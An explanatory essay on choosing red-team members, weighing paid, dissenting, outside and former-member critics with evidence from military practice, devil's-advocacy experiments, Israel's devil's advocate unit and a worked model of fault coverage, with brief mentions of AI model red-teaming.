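# Who Should Be on a Red Team: Paid Reviewers, Dissenters, Outsiders and Former Members

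## What is a red team, and who can be on it?

A red team is a group asked to find faults in a plan, argument, organisation or system so that its owners can improve it. Armies set up red teams to attack their own war plans, companies hire them to break into company computers, and AI developers use them to provoke a model into bad behaviour before customers do. The commissioner is the person or body that sets up the red team and receives its findings.

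Commissioners can appoint trusted colleagues or declared opponents, specialists or newcomers, volunteers or hired professionals, and these people probably won't all find the same faults. One proposal, from a 2023 essay about the effective altruism movement, is to pay critics with a variety of views and seek out people who have left the movement or never joined it. This sensible-sounding proposal combines several empirical claims, some of which could be right while others are wrong.

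### One name, three activities

Some red teams play an enemy. At US Army training centres, units fight an "Opposing Force" that uses the tactics and equipment an adversary presumably has. In computer security, hackers break into a network as a criminal would, but with the owner's permission. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (US Defense Science Board task force, 2003) lists a typical failure of such teams, in which the members fail to capture the enemy's culture and produce a mirror image of their own side.

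Other red teams criticise a plan or an argument without playing a role. In 1998 a commission on the ballistic missile threat to the United States looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions. The Board counts this as red teaming, but usage varies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) keeps "red team" for the critics and uses "red cell" for people who take on an adversary's viewpoint. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on the subject, uses "red team" in almost the opposite way. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Red Team*, a notice of that book, he reserves the term for groups that adopt the adversary's viewpoint, and excludes a "B team" that develops a competing analysis from the policymaker's own side.

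The newest use of "red team" is for a group that probes AI models. Users may push a chatbot into hateful, pornographic or biased output, by accident or on purpose, and the red team tries to do so first (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that this work has become a hunt for flaws in single models and neglects questions a critic would ask earlier, such as whether the problem needs AI at all.

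The difference matters for choosing people because someone who is very good at getting slurs out of a chatbot may have nothing useful to say about whether the company should be building it. Similarly, evidence about hackers does not necessarily apply to critics of a moral argument.

Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The more common explanation is that American planners in the Cold War used red for the Soviet Union and blue for themselves. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to as early as the 1960s. The two explanations could both be true, since the planners may have adopted an old colour scheme that happened to suit a communist opponent. The National Security Agency brought red teams into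 computer security in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers gathered at DEF CON, a hacker conference, to attack the largest language models.

### The choices a commissioner makes

The most obvious choice is between insiders, who belong to the group under criticism, former members, who have left it, and outsiders, who have never belonged to it. The US Army's training command used insiders when it set up a "Devil's Advocate" organisation to review the Army's own concepts and requirements. The US Missile Defense Agency used outsiders. It had a red team made up entirely of British citizens, who studied the American system from unclassified and foreign sources and had no direct contact with the people building it. Former members are harder to find in the military record. Donald Rumsfeld was a former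 secretary of defense when he chaired the 1998 missile commission, which the Defense Science Board judged had perhaps affected the management of missile defence more than any other external red team. He fits the category only loosely, because the commission was mainly disputing the work of the intelligence agencies.

In AI, the boundary between insiders and outsiders is less clear. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study in China, covers red teamers inside technology companies, outsourced red teamers, and staff of independent red-teaming firms. An outsourced tester is not the company's employee but may still depend on it for the next contract. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests or reviews an AI developer's models or safety claims.

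Dissent can also be authentic or assigned. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. Assigned dissent, or devil's advocacy, comes from someone whose job is to argue that view, whatever they believe. The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood (the UK handbook dates the office to 1587, while Gillespie and colleagues, following Zenko, put it in the thirteenth century). After being surprised by the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israeli intelligence made assigned dissent a standing job by creating a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* to challenge prevailing assumptions. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests rotating the role among colleagues, preferably ones who had little part in making the plan. It also warns that a half-hearted performance can do harm by making the planners more confident in a plan that nobody has really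 tested.

Missile defence also provides an example of authentic dissent. Theodore Postol of MIT analysed photographs and other evidence of how Patriot missiles had performed in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board described work like his as "free red teaming", although strictly he was not a red team, because nobody had commissioned the work.

Members of a red team can also differ from one another. Viewpoint diversity means differences in beliefs, values, theories or methods. Demographic diversity means differences in age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and similar traits. Writers often conflate the two, but a team can easily have one without the other. President Kennedy sought viewpoint diversity during the Cuban missile crisis, when he picked his committee of advisers partly to counterbalance those who wanted a strong military response. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming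 with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) is about demographic diversity. In that study, members of stigmatised groups probe language models for stereotypes, on the reasoning that the make-up of a red team determines which values and risks get attention.

Expertise varies independently of both. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) divides the human testers in earlier AI studies into expert red-teamers, experts in other domains, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay). The UK handbook recommends a team of four to eight that mixes subject experts with clever people who do not know the topic. The American missile defence programme tried a team with no special expertise. In its Countermeasures Hands-On Program, about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees were given a problem and access to ordinary tools and commercial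 electronics, but no classified information. They often built working countermeasures to American defences, and several of these went into flight tests.

That result is impressive, but it is hard to say what produced it. The participants were young and inexpert, had no access to inside information, and had a workshop and a concrete task. Most real red teams also differ from each other in several ways, so one team's success rarely shows how much any single difference mattered.

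Payment takes at least five forms:

- **Nothing.** The DEF CON volunteers worked for free.
- **A salary.** Gillespie and colleagues point out that a company's own red-teamers have job security, but may be unable to refuse an assignment or to voice concerns in public.
- **Payment per finding.** This is the usual arrangement in a bug bounty, where outside hackers report security flaws. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Meet the Hackers* (2022) describes the kinds of people who take part in the ministry's own.
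- **A prize.** Effective altruists ran a contest for criticism of their movement in 2022.
- **A flat fee.** The critic gets the same sum whatever the result. A year's funding for a known critic to write up their case would be an example.

Some arrangements fit none of these categories. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts. Gillespie and colleagues note that such partnerships tend to compensate experts with prestige, job prospects or free use of the developer's models.

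Finally, red teams differ in who selects their members. In the UK handbook the sponsor sets the question and the leader of the red team picks the people. The Defense Science Board thought that when a red team examines a whole organisation, the executive in charge should not delegate the choice. An outside body can also create the team, as Congress did with the 1998 missile commission. In other cases the members select themselves. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American exercise whose online qualifying round was open to any resident aged eighteen or over. Choosing the members gives a commissioner a good deal of control over the verdict. The UK handbook mentions unscrupulous commissioners who use a red team for a "hatchet job", and a commissioner who wants reassurance could presumably pick gentle critics just as easily.

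### The *Doing EA Better* proposal

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some work on global poverty or animal welfare, and others on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Many rank advanced AI first among these risks, and through this work the movement shares many people, arguments and funders with the field of AI safety. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, "red teaming" in effective altruism means looking for errors in popular or prestigious views that members hold.

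In January 2023 about ten members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, an essay of more than 20,000 words. They had written most of it before November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost one of its largest sources of money. *Doing EA Better* suggests dozens of reforms, and a short passage on red teams proposes that they be paid, that they include people with a variety of views, and that organisations actively recruit former members and people who never belonged. The essay also proposes that organisations set up, within six months, a clear way for red teams' results to feed into decisions.

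Their first reason is that the movement is too uniform. They describe the typical member as a white man in his twenties or thirties who studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university, and they say hiring and funding favour more people like him. They argue that similar people share blind spots, and cite as an example that people who specialised in foreseeing catastrophes did not foresee the collapse of FTX, their own funder.

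The paper also argues that the movement is insular, with members who read each other's blog posts and ignore whole disciplines that have studied disasters for decades. It adds that the movement welcomes "shallow" technical corrections far more readily than "deep" challenges to its basic commitments.

Fear of losing funding is the reason that bears most directly on outsiders and former members. A few closely connected funders paid for much of the work on existential risk, so an insider who attacked the orthodoxy risked their income. The essay cites the case of Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote a paper criticising some of the movement's approaches to existential risk. According to the essay, several senior figures tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. If insiders keep quiet for this reason, a red team of insiders will miss the faults that are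 dangerous to mention. The essay also questions whether orthodox members could argue the other side accurately on request, and recommends that organisations hire people who can play devil's advocate "authentically". A shorter extract, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, repeats these recommendations.

The case rests on a real mechanism, and the authors' anonymity is some evidence that the fear was genuine. But much of the support is personal experience, as the authors acknowledge. They also treat diversity as one thing, beneficial "along essentially all dimensions", though differences of opinion and differences of nationality might have quite different effects on the number of faults a team finds. They offer little on former members beyond the remark that interesting critiques often come from people who left the movement in disappointment or were pushed out.

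They then add, in brackets, "yes, this category includes a couple of us". So some of the authors were recommending people like themselves for paid work, and the essay mentions elsewhere that nobody had paid them for it and that most of them were living on precarious grants or savings. To their credit, they disclosed this. Their interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, but not a reason to dismiss the proposal, because people who have been through something are often the ones who know about it.

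### What counts as a good critique

Testing the proposal requires a way to tell better critiques from worse ones. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists success criteria among the questions an AI red team's organisers should settle in advance. Four measures cover most of what a commissioner could want.

Coverage is the share of existing faults that the red team finds. A false positive is a reported fault that turns out not to be one. If a plan contains ten faults and a red team reports eight, of which five are real, its coverage is 50% and the other three reports are false positives. The two should be counted separately because a more hostile team could easily raise both, by finding more real faults and also objecting to more things that are fine. False positives waste the plan owners' time and probably make them slower to believe the next report.

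Both numbers are hard to get in practice. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real plan, so exact coverage figures come mostly from experiments in which researchers planted the faults. Counting false positives requires an arbiter, a third party who decides whether a reported fault is real and how serious it is, because the critic and the plan's owner each have a stake in the answer.

The third measure is the importance of the faults a red team finds. Japanese planners rehearsed the attack on Pearl Harbor in war games, and it sank or disabled most of the American battleships, as they intended. The Defense Science Board argued that they had chosen the wrong target, because destroying the workshops, dry docks and oil stores would have delayed the American response for longer. A red team could have found many small errors in the plan without questioning the choice of target.

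The last measure of a red team is whether anyone acts on its findings. The US Air Force's red team counts itself successful when its data changes a development plan or a purchase. The young engineers of the Countermeasures Hands-On Program may have failed by that standard, because the Defense Science Board could not tell whether their working devices had much effect on the missile defence programme. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" when there is no process for tracking and fixing the problems it finds. But a commissioner can act on a false positive, or reject a sound criticism because the fix would cost too much, so whether a plan changes is not enough to show whether the critique was good.

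## Does a critic have to believe the criticism?

*Doing EA Better* advises hiring people who can play devil's advocate "authentically". Taken literally, this is close to a contradiction, since a devil's advocate dissents on request. The advice makes more sense if believing a criticism improves it in a way that pretending to believe it can't.

Critics who believe the criticism may be more effective than role-players, partly because they know the arguments. Someone who has thought for years that a plan is mistaken has collected evidence against it and heard the usual replies. A colleague who took on the role this morning has to invent objections, and some of them will be weak. Believers also tend to persist when the group pushes back, whereas a role-player can stop once they have done what the role requires.

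Persistence seems to matter. Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment by Serge Moscovici in which confederates (people secretly working for the experimenter) called blue slides green. When the confederates did this consistently, 32% of the real participants agreed at least once that a slide was green. The figure was 8% when the confederates wavered and less than 1% in the control condition. The confederates didn't believe what they were saying and only had to look as if they did. They were also wrong, so a persistent critic can presumably persuade people of flaws that don't exist.

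The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues in her review *Minority Influence Theory* that dissenters help a group even when they are wrong, because the other members search for more information and consider more options. She thinks people who only play the role of dissenter don't have this effect. Listeners know they can't change the mind of someone who is acting, so they have little reason to engage and may instead rehearse the arguments for their own view.

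If believers have better arguments, a red team of believers should find more faults. Persistence and visible conviction, by contrast, affect how listeners respond once a critic has raised a fault. The most famous experiments on sincerity deal almost entirely with listeners, which limits how much someone commissioning a red team can learn from those experiments.

### Assigned dissent against no dissent

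Management researchers began with the easier question of whether assigned dissent is better than no dissent. They usually compare three procedures. In devil's advocacy, some members of a group attack the plan the others propose. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also propose a rival plan based on opposing assumptions. In the consensus procedure, the group just talks until it agrees.

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) reports the standard version of the experiment. Business students analysed a company case in groups, and judges rated each group's assumptions and recommendations. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry scored higher on both than groups seeking consensus, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with the process and more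 willing to accept their own decisions.

Students discussing a case may not behave like people who run companies, so the follow-up studied up-and-coming middle managers. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, again found that groups with organised conflict made better decisions. Members of these groups said they had reconsidered their own assumptions more, and they were again less willing to accept their group's decision. This time devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry did equally well. With practice, the managers made better decisions, took less time over them and reacted more favourably to the methods, so a single trial may underestimate the value of assigned dissent.

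Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups with their own members working alone. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better recommendations than their best individual member, while consensus groups didn't significantly beat even their average member. Beating the best member is the harder test, because a group can beat its average member simply by deferring to the cleverest one. Passing it suggests that the argument itself improved the recommendations.

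Other results are less clear. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a business simulation game instead of a written case. Dialectical inquiry led groups to budget more for factories and research than devil's advocacy, consensus or an unstructured control did. Participants also liked the conflict methods better than consensus, the opposite of the 1986 finding. But the study had only 16 student groups and eight groups of managers, so each of the four conditions had just two groups of managers. A larger research budget also isn't necessarily a better decision. Still, Chanin and Simko fairly object that the earlier work's outcomes depended on judges' opinions of a plan that nobody carried out.

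Studies also disagree about which of the two conflict methods works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, a review of the 52 studies that followed the first one in 1969, found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The difference might come from the setting, or from which companies agree to let researchers observe them trying dialectical inquiry.

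A commissioner probably doesn't need to know whether authentic dissent works better than assigned dissent. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the research on devil's advocacy and, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. So assigned dissent seems to help. A direct comparison is needed to show whether authentic dissent helps more.

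### The same words, with and without conviction

Nemeth and her students at Berkeley made that comparison in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a book extract in Spirituality & Health.

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them to discuss a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". All of them privately favoured less than $150,000. The computer actually showed each participant prepared messages that supposedly came from the other three. In one condition, everybody agreed on low compensation. In another, one person argued for a high sum and apparently meant it. In the third, the same person made the same arguments, but participants knew that the experimenter had asked for them.

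Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of the low figure they had started with. If this holds generally, a devil's advocate can leave a group more attached to its plan, which is roughly the danger of a half-hearted performance described in the UK handbook. In this experiment, though, the performance wasn't half-hearted, since the devil's advocate and the dissenter used identical words.

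The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better devil's advocate could match a sincere dissenter. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with a confederate typing from a script. She used the same script in every condition, but appeared as either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one who participants knew disagreed with what she was arguing, and one who they knew agreed with it. Afterwards the participants wrote down as many solutions as they could.

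Only sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions. The three devil's advocates did about equally badly. The last one's result is surprising, because she believed what she was saying and her listeners knew she did. The only difference between her and the sincere dissenter was that the experimenter had asked her to speak.

So the problem seems to come from asking someone to argue a position, and whether they believe it may not matter much. This weakens the case for hiring people who play devil's advocate "authentically", since that arrangement is very close to the one that failed. It shouldn't rule the idea out, because a single experiment that finds no difference between three versions is weak evidence that they are equivalent, and being told to argue a position differs from being hired because one already argues it. But a commissioner who finds a true believer and then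 introduces them as "our devil's advocate" may lose part of what they paid for.

These experiments are convincing because both kinds of dissenter followed the same script, so better arguments can't explain the result. But the script also prevents the experiments from testing whether believers have better arguments, since nobody in either study came up with a criticism of their own. "Authentic" described only how the dissenter appeared to the audience, and the confederate in the sincere condition was acting too.

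### Groups that really disagree

Other researchers have used people who actually disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations and asked each of them which alternative they preferred. They then formed 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same alternative, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and the rest didn't.

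The study measured bias in what information a group looks for. Groups that have settled on a favourite tend to ask for material that supports it, which is a problem when they are checking a plan for faults. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Devil's advocacy still reduced it somewhat, a more favourable result for the technique than Nemeth's. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues identified confidence as an important link between disagreement and reduced bias. Presumably a real dissenter makes a group less sure of its choice, and therefore more willing to read the case against it.

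This design has the opposite strengths from Nemeth's. The dissenters were sincere and used their own words, so their advantage could have come from better arguments, persistence, visible conviction, or just because two votes out of three feel less conclusive than three out of three. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Together, the two lines of work make a decent case that real disagreement beats assigned disagreement among working adults, and that at least part of the advantage probably survives when the arguments are the same. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, a later study of 135 groups by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, found that disagreement nobody had assigned also improved decisions, though that concerns the effect of mixed views more than of sincerity.

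A commissioner can combine real and assigned dissent. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing project. They formed three-person groups, some unanimous and some divided, to make a series of investment decisions. In half of the conditions, one member had to play devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate. The role may have given a doubter permission to keep objecting after losing the first vote, or obliged the majority to hear the case again. The result suggests that assigned dissent works better for bringing out existing doubts than for replacing them.

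### When nobody disagrees, or nobody dares to

A commissioner can't order authentic dissent. If everyone in the organisation likes the plan, the commissioner can either ask a colleague to attack it, which takes five minutes, or search elsewhere for people who dislike it.

Even Nemeth allows for something close to a substitute for authentic dissent. She told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a long and serious written case against one's own decision is like a clone of it. This is encouraging for red teams, whose work usually ends in a written report. It may also mean that effort is part of what makes dissent convincing, and a colleague who says "let me just play devil's advocate for a moment" has made very little effort.

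Assigned dissent also protects the speaker. A junior employee who thinks the director's plan is foolish can say so much more safely when assigned to criticize it. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes giving the dissenter's role to a language model. Members with unpopular views would pass them to the model, which would present them as its own objections, so the group would hear sincere criticism without being told that it came from a member.

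Assigning someone the role of critic protects them because listeners can't tell whether they mean what they say. If Nemeth is right, the same uncertainty makes it easier for listeners to discount the criticism. An organisation where people are afraid to speak may still prefer a discounted objection to silence, and Schwenk's results suggest that it would be right to. Reducing the fear would be better, but the person commissioning the red team can't always do that quickly.

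Some people may also need less protection than others. In *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) developed a 26-item questionnaire that measures how inclined someone is to play devil's advocate, and validated it in four studies with 1,481 participants in total. They say researchers know little about when and why people volunteer to argue the other side. A commissioner might one day use such a questionnaire to choose critics, though someone who enjoys disagreeing won't necessarily be good at finding faults.

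### Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit

Israel's *Ipcha Mistabra* unit is the best-known attempt to make assigned dissent permanent. Its Aramaic nickname means roughly "the opposite appears to be the case". The Agranat Commission, which investigated the intelligence failure of 1973, recommended creating the unit. Its members examine unlikely scenarios and write assessments that compete with those of military intelligence's Research Department.

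The unit belongs to the Research Department, but the colonel in charge reports to the head of Military Intelligence. This is a sensible precaution because the people whose assessments the unit criticizes don't decide whether its reports go up the chain of command, and the colonel's direct superior wants to know if the department is wrong.

The unit's record is harder to judge. In 2008 its head said there weren't many cases in which the contrary assessment had turned out to be right. He gave one exception, from before Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000. Intelligence assessments predicted an apocalyptic war in the north, while the unit said Hezbollah would keep the border quiet. Hezbollah mostly did so until 2006. As this case shows, a devil's advocate can be less alarmed than the consensus.

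People whose job is to contradict a competent department should be expected to have a low success rate. Suppose the department makes 100 assessments and gets five wrong. A unit that argues against all 100 catches every error, but only 5% of its objections are right. Now suppose a sceptic who objects only when convinced challenges four of the wrong assessments and ten of the sound ones. The sceptic catches 80% of the errors, and 29% of the objections are right, so a busy general can reasonably give the sceptic more attention than the unit.

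So listeners may be partly right to discount assigned dissent. When a critic would have objected anyway, the fact that they objected carries no information, and listeners have only the content of the objection to judge. This problem gets worse the longer one person holds the role. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates*, a trade article for people who run corporate training, warns that a permanent devil's advocate can start to sound like a broken record. One remedy is for critics to say how likely they think each objection is to be correct, so that readers can distinguish real concerns from objections raised only because the role requires them.

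The Israeli press reported in January 2024 that the unit's head had tried repeatedly to warn of a possible Hamas attack, and had written directly to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the political leadership on 21 and 26 September 2023. Hamas's attack on 7 October still took Israel by surprise.

To some extent, the unit seems to have worked and its readers to have failed. The critics warned the people who could act about a very serious danger. But one correct warning is little evidence of the unit's coverage or its rate of false positives without a count of the other warnings it sent over the years. The record of the letters also doesn't show why their readers did too little. They may have discounted the letters because contradicting the consensus was the unit's job, but they may equally have found the consensus more persuasive or had no time to change the army's plans.

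The colonel doesn't fit neatly into either category of dissent. His job was to disagree, but he wrote to the country's whole leadership twice in a week, so he probably believed his criticism. If so, he was in much the same position as the devil's advocate in Nemeth's second experiment who believed her own arguments.

### From short experiments to hired experts

The use of students is a weaker reason to dismiss this research than people often think. The 1989 follow-up used middle managers and the 2002 experiment used employees and managers, and assigned dissent and real disagreement helped there too. The larger problem is that the participants had no history together, had nothing to lose, and didn't have to keep working with the dissenter afterward.

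Evidence from real teams is less encouraging. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis, covers disagreements over strategy among top managers. Such dissent is clearly authentic, yet it was associated with worse relationships and with poorer exchange and discussion of information, the process it is supposed to improve. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by de Wit and colleagues, which combined 95 results and a total sample of 7,201. On average, disagreement about the work itself, as opposed to personal friction, had almost no correlation with team performance (−0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.04).

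These findings are mostly correlations. They don't show that dissent does damage, because a failing company gives its managers plenty to disagree about. An average of zero could also hide benefits in some teams and harm in others. De Dreu and Weingart argue that mild conflict can help, but that the benefit fades as the conflict intensifies. Still, the improvements seen in a one-hour experiment won't necessarily appear in an organisation. Hiring a critic may avoid some of the harm, because the critic leaves after delivering a harsh report and the managers who receive it don't have to trust each other any less, but no experiment here tested this.

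The outcomes measured are also a poor match for red teaming. Researchers counted thoughts, solutions and requests for information, or had judges score a plan. None of the main experiments planted faults in a plan and counted how many each kind of critic found. A group that thinks more evenly about both sides should find more faults, but that is an inference, and it concerns the people listening to the critic. A commissioner who hires an expert is mostly paying the expert to find faults that the organisation couldn't have found by thinking harder.

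For such experts, the quality of the arguments, which Nemeth held constant, could easily matter more than sincerity. A structural engineer who thinks a bridge is probably fine, but is paid to spend a week working out how it might collapse, could well find more flaws than a passionate opponent of the bridge who knows nothing about steel. Sincerity probably matters more in disputes about basic assumptions, where critics find it harder to reconstruct a view they have never held and can't settle the matter by pointing to a concrete defect. The "deep" criticism that *Doing EA Better* calls for is mostly of this kind.

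The Catholic Church has tried something close to what that essay proposes. It abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983, but later, when it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against her. Hitchens had already called her a fraud, so he was clearly not playing a part. The Church heard him out and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he improved the scrutiny of the evidence anyway. He may have, but he too was asked to argue a view he already held, and in her own experiment listeners gained nothing extra from a critic like that.

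## Do people with different views find more faults?

A commissioner who can't choose between a sincere opponent and a well-informed colleague can hire both. *Doing EA Better* recommends something like this when it asks for red teams with a variety of views. It describes diversity as one of the main predictors of collective intelligence, or how well a group thinks. Mixed teams may well find more faults, but that depends on which faults the plan has, how much the members' abilities overlap, and whether a fault that one member finds still gets reported after the group discusses it.

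### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose an organisation's plan has two types of fault. Type A faults are ones like an error in the budget, and type B faults are ones like a doubtful assumption that everyone there shares. An insider has a 50% chance of finding each type A fault and a 5% chance of finding each type B fault. A dissenter, who disagrees with the organisation's outlook, has a 20% chance with type A and a 40% chance with type B.

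A team misses a fault only if every member misses it. If the members work independently, the chance of this is the product of their individual chances of missing it, so:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first member's chance of finding the fault, p₂ the second member's, and so on. Five insiders find 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% of type A faults and 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of type B faults. Three insiders and two dissenters find 1 − 0.5³ × 0.8² = 92% of type A and 1 − 0.95³ × 0.6² = 69% of type B.

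| Team | Type A found | Type B found | All faults found, if 20% are type B | All faults found, if 50% are type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five insiders | 97% | 23% | 82% | 60% |
| Four insiders, one dissenter | 95% | 51% | 86% | 73% |
| Three insiders, two dissenters | 92% | 69% | 87% | 81% |
| Five dissenters | 67% | 92% | 72% | 80% |

Replacing two insiders with dissenters therefore lowers type A coverage by 4.9 percentage points and raises type B coverage by 46.5 points. If b is the share of faults that are type B, the mixed team finds more faults overall when 0.465 × b is greater than 0.049 × (1 − b), which is true when b exceeds about 9.5%.

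The break-even point is so low because the fifth insider mostly finds the same faults as the other four. Replacing that insider with a dissenter more than doubles the team's type B coverage and lowers its type A coverage by only two points.

A commissioner doesn't know b, and past reports are a misleading guide to it. If 20% of the faults are type B, they will make up only about 5.5% of the faults that an all-insider team reports, because insiders miss most of them. A commissioner reading that report could wrongly conclude that type B faults are too rare to justify hiring a dissenter.

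### What can reverse the result

Coverage doesn't account for false reports. Suppose the plan has 20 real faults, of which four are type B. On average, five insiders find 16.4 of them and the mixed team finds 17.5. Suppose also that each insider makes two false reports, while each dissenter, who knows the plan less well and likes it less, makes six. The insiders then produce 10 false reports and the mixed team produces 18. With the mixed team, the commissioner gets about one more real fault and eight more false reports, and the share of reports that are correct falls from 62% to 49%. That could be well worth it if a report takes ten minutes to check, but not if each one takes an engineer a week.

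The example also gives every fault equal weight. Critics with unusual views might report many problems that matter only to people who share those views. If 20% of faults are type B, five insiders are the better team when a typical type B fault matters less than about 42% as much as a typical type A fault. But type B faults could also matter more, as with the Pearl Harbor planners' choice of target, a single mistake that was worse than many small ones. If a type B fault matters ten times as much as a type A fault, the mixed team is better even when just over 1% of faults are type B.

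The formula also assumes that members work independently, which is a strong assumption for people who have read the same books. If the two dissenters think so much alike that they always find the same faults, the mixed team finds only 90% of type A faults and 49% of type B, and it breaks even when 21% of faults are type B. A team of four insiders and one dissenter does better on both types, because the second dissenter adds nothing and takes a place that an insider could fill.

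Five insiders who think exactly alike find no more faults than one insider does, which is 50% of type A faults and 5% of type B faults. *Doing EA Better* describes effective altruism as homogeneous, which would put its insiders somewhere between thinking exactly alike and being fully independent. A dissenter is worth more when the insiders think more alike.

A commissioner should consider whether candidates miss the same faults. A difference of opinion is only a rough sign that they don't, since two economists who vote for different parties may check a cost estimate the same way and miss the same error.

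### Does diversity trump ability?

In the worked example, dissenters can improve a team even when they find fewer faults individually than insiders do. If 20% of faults are type B, an insider working alone finds 41% of all faults and a dissenter finds 24%. A commissioner who ranked candidates by individual performance would hire five insiders and get the weaker team. A dissenter working alone finds fewer faults than an insider whenever type B faults make up less than about 46% of the total, but two dissenters improve the team once that share passes 9.5%.

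The best-known mathematical argument for diverse teams is Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which modelled teams of simple agents searching for good solutions. In the model, a team of randomly selected agents did better than a team of the agents that performed best alone.

In the simplest version of their model, the possible solutions lie on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value. An agent is a set of three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. This agent checks two places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries seven places and eleven, and stops when none of its steps leads to an improvement. In a team, the second agent starts where the first one stopped, and the agents take turns until none of them can improve on the current position. The best individual agents tend to have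 similar step lengths, so they stop at the same places. Randomly chosen agents are individually weaker, but one of them can often continue from where another stopped.

In *Making the Difference*, an article for managers, Page calls this benefit superadditivity, because a combination of tools can achieve more than the tools do separately. Red teams sometimes work this way, as when one member notices that a plan depends on an unsupported assumption and another knows the data that refute it. But when members simply list faults, they don't build on each other's work, and the coverage formula is the better description.

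Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which needs several assumptions:

- No agent ever moves to a worse solution.
- No single agent always finds the best solution.
- Wherever the search stops short of the best solution, some agent in the population can improve on it.
- One type of agent is better on average than all the others.

Given these assumptions and a large enough pool of candidates, a sufficiently large random team will almost certainly beat an equally large team of top performers. This result is narrower than the slogan "diversity trumps ability" suggests, because the theorem compares a team of identical agents with a varied one. There are only finitely many types of agent, so a huge pool contains enough copies of the best one to fill the team of top performers, and those copies all get stuck at the same solutions. The random team is large enough to include every type, so some member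 can always improve on the current solution until the team reaches the best one.

The assumptions are also demanding if the agents are critics. An agent who never moves to a worse solution is like a critic who never reports a fault that isn't there, or whose colleagues always recognise the mistake. A commissioner can't count on that, or on the third assumption, which means that for every fault somebody in the pool would see it.

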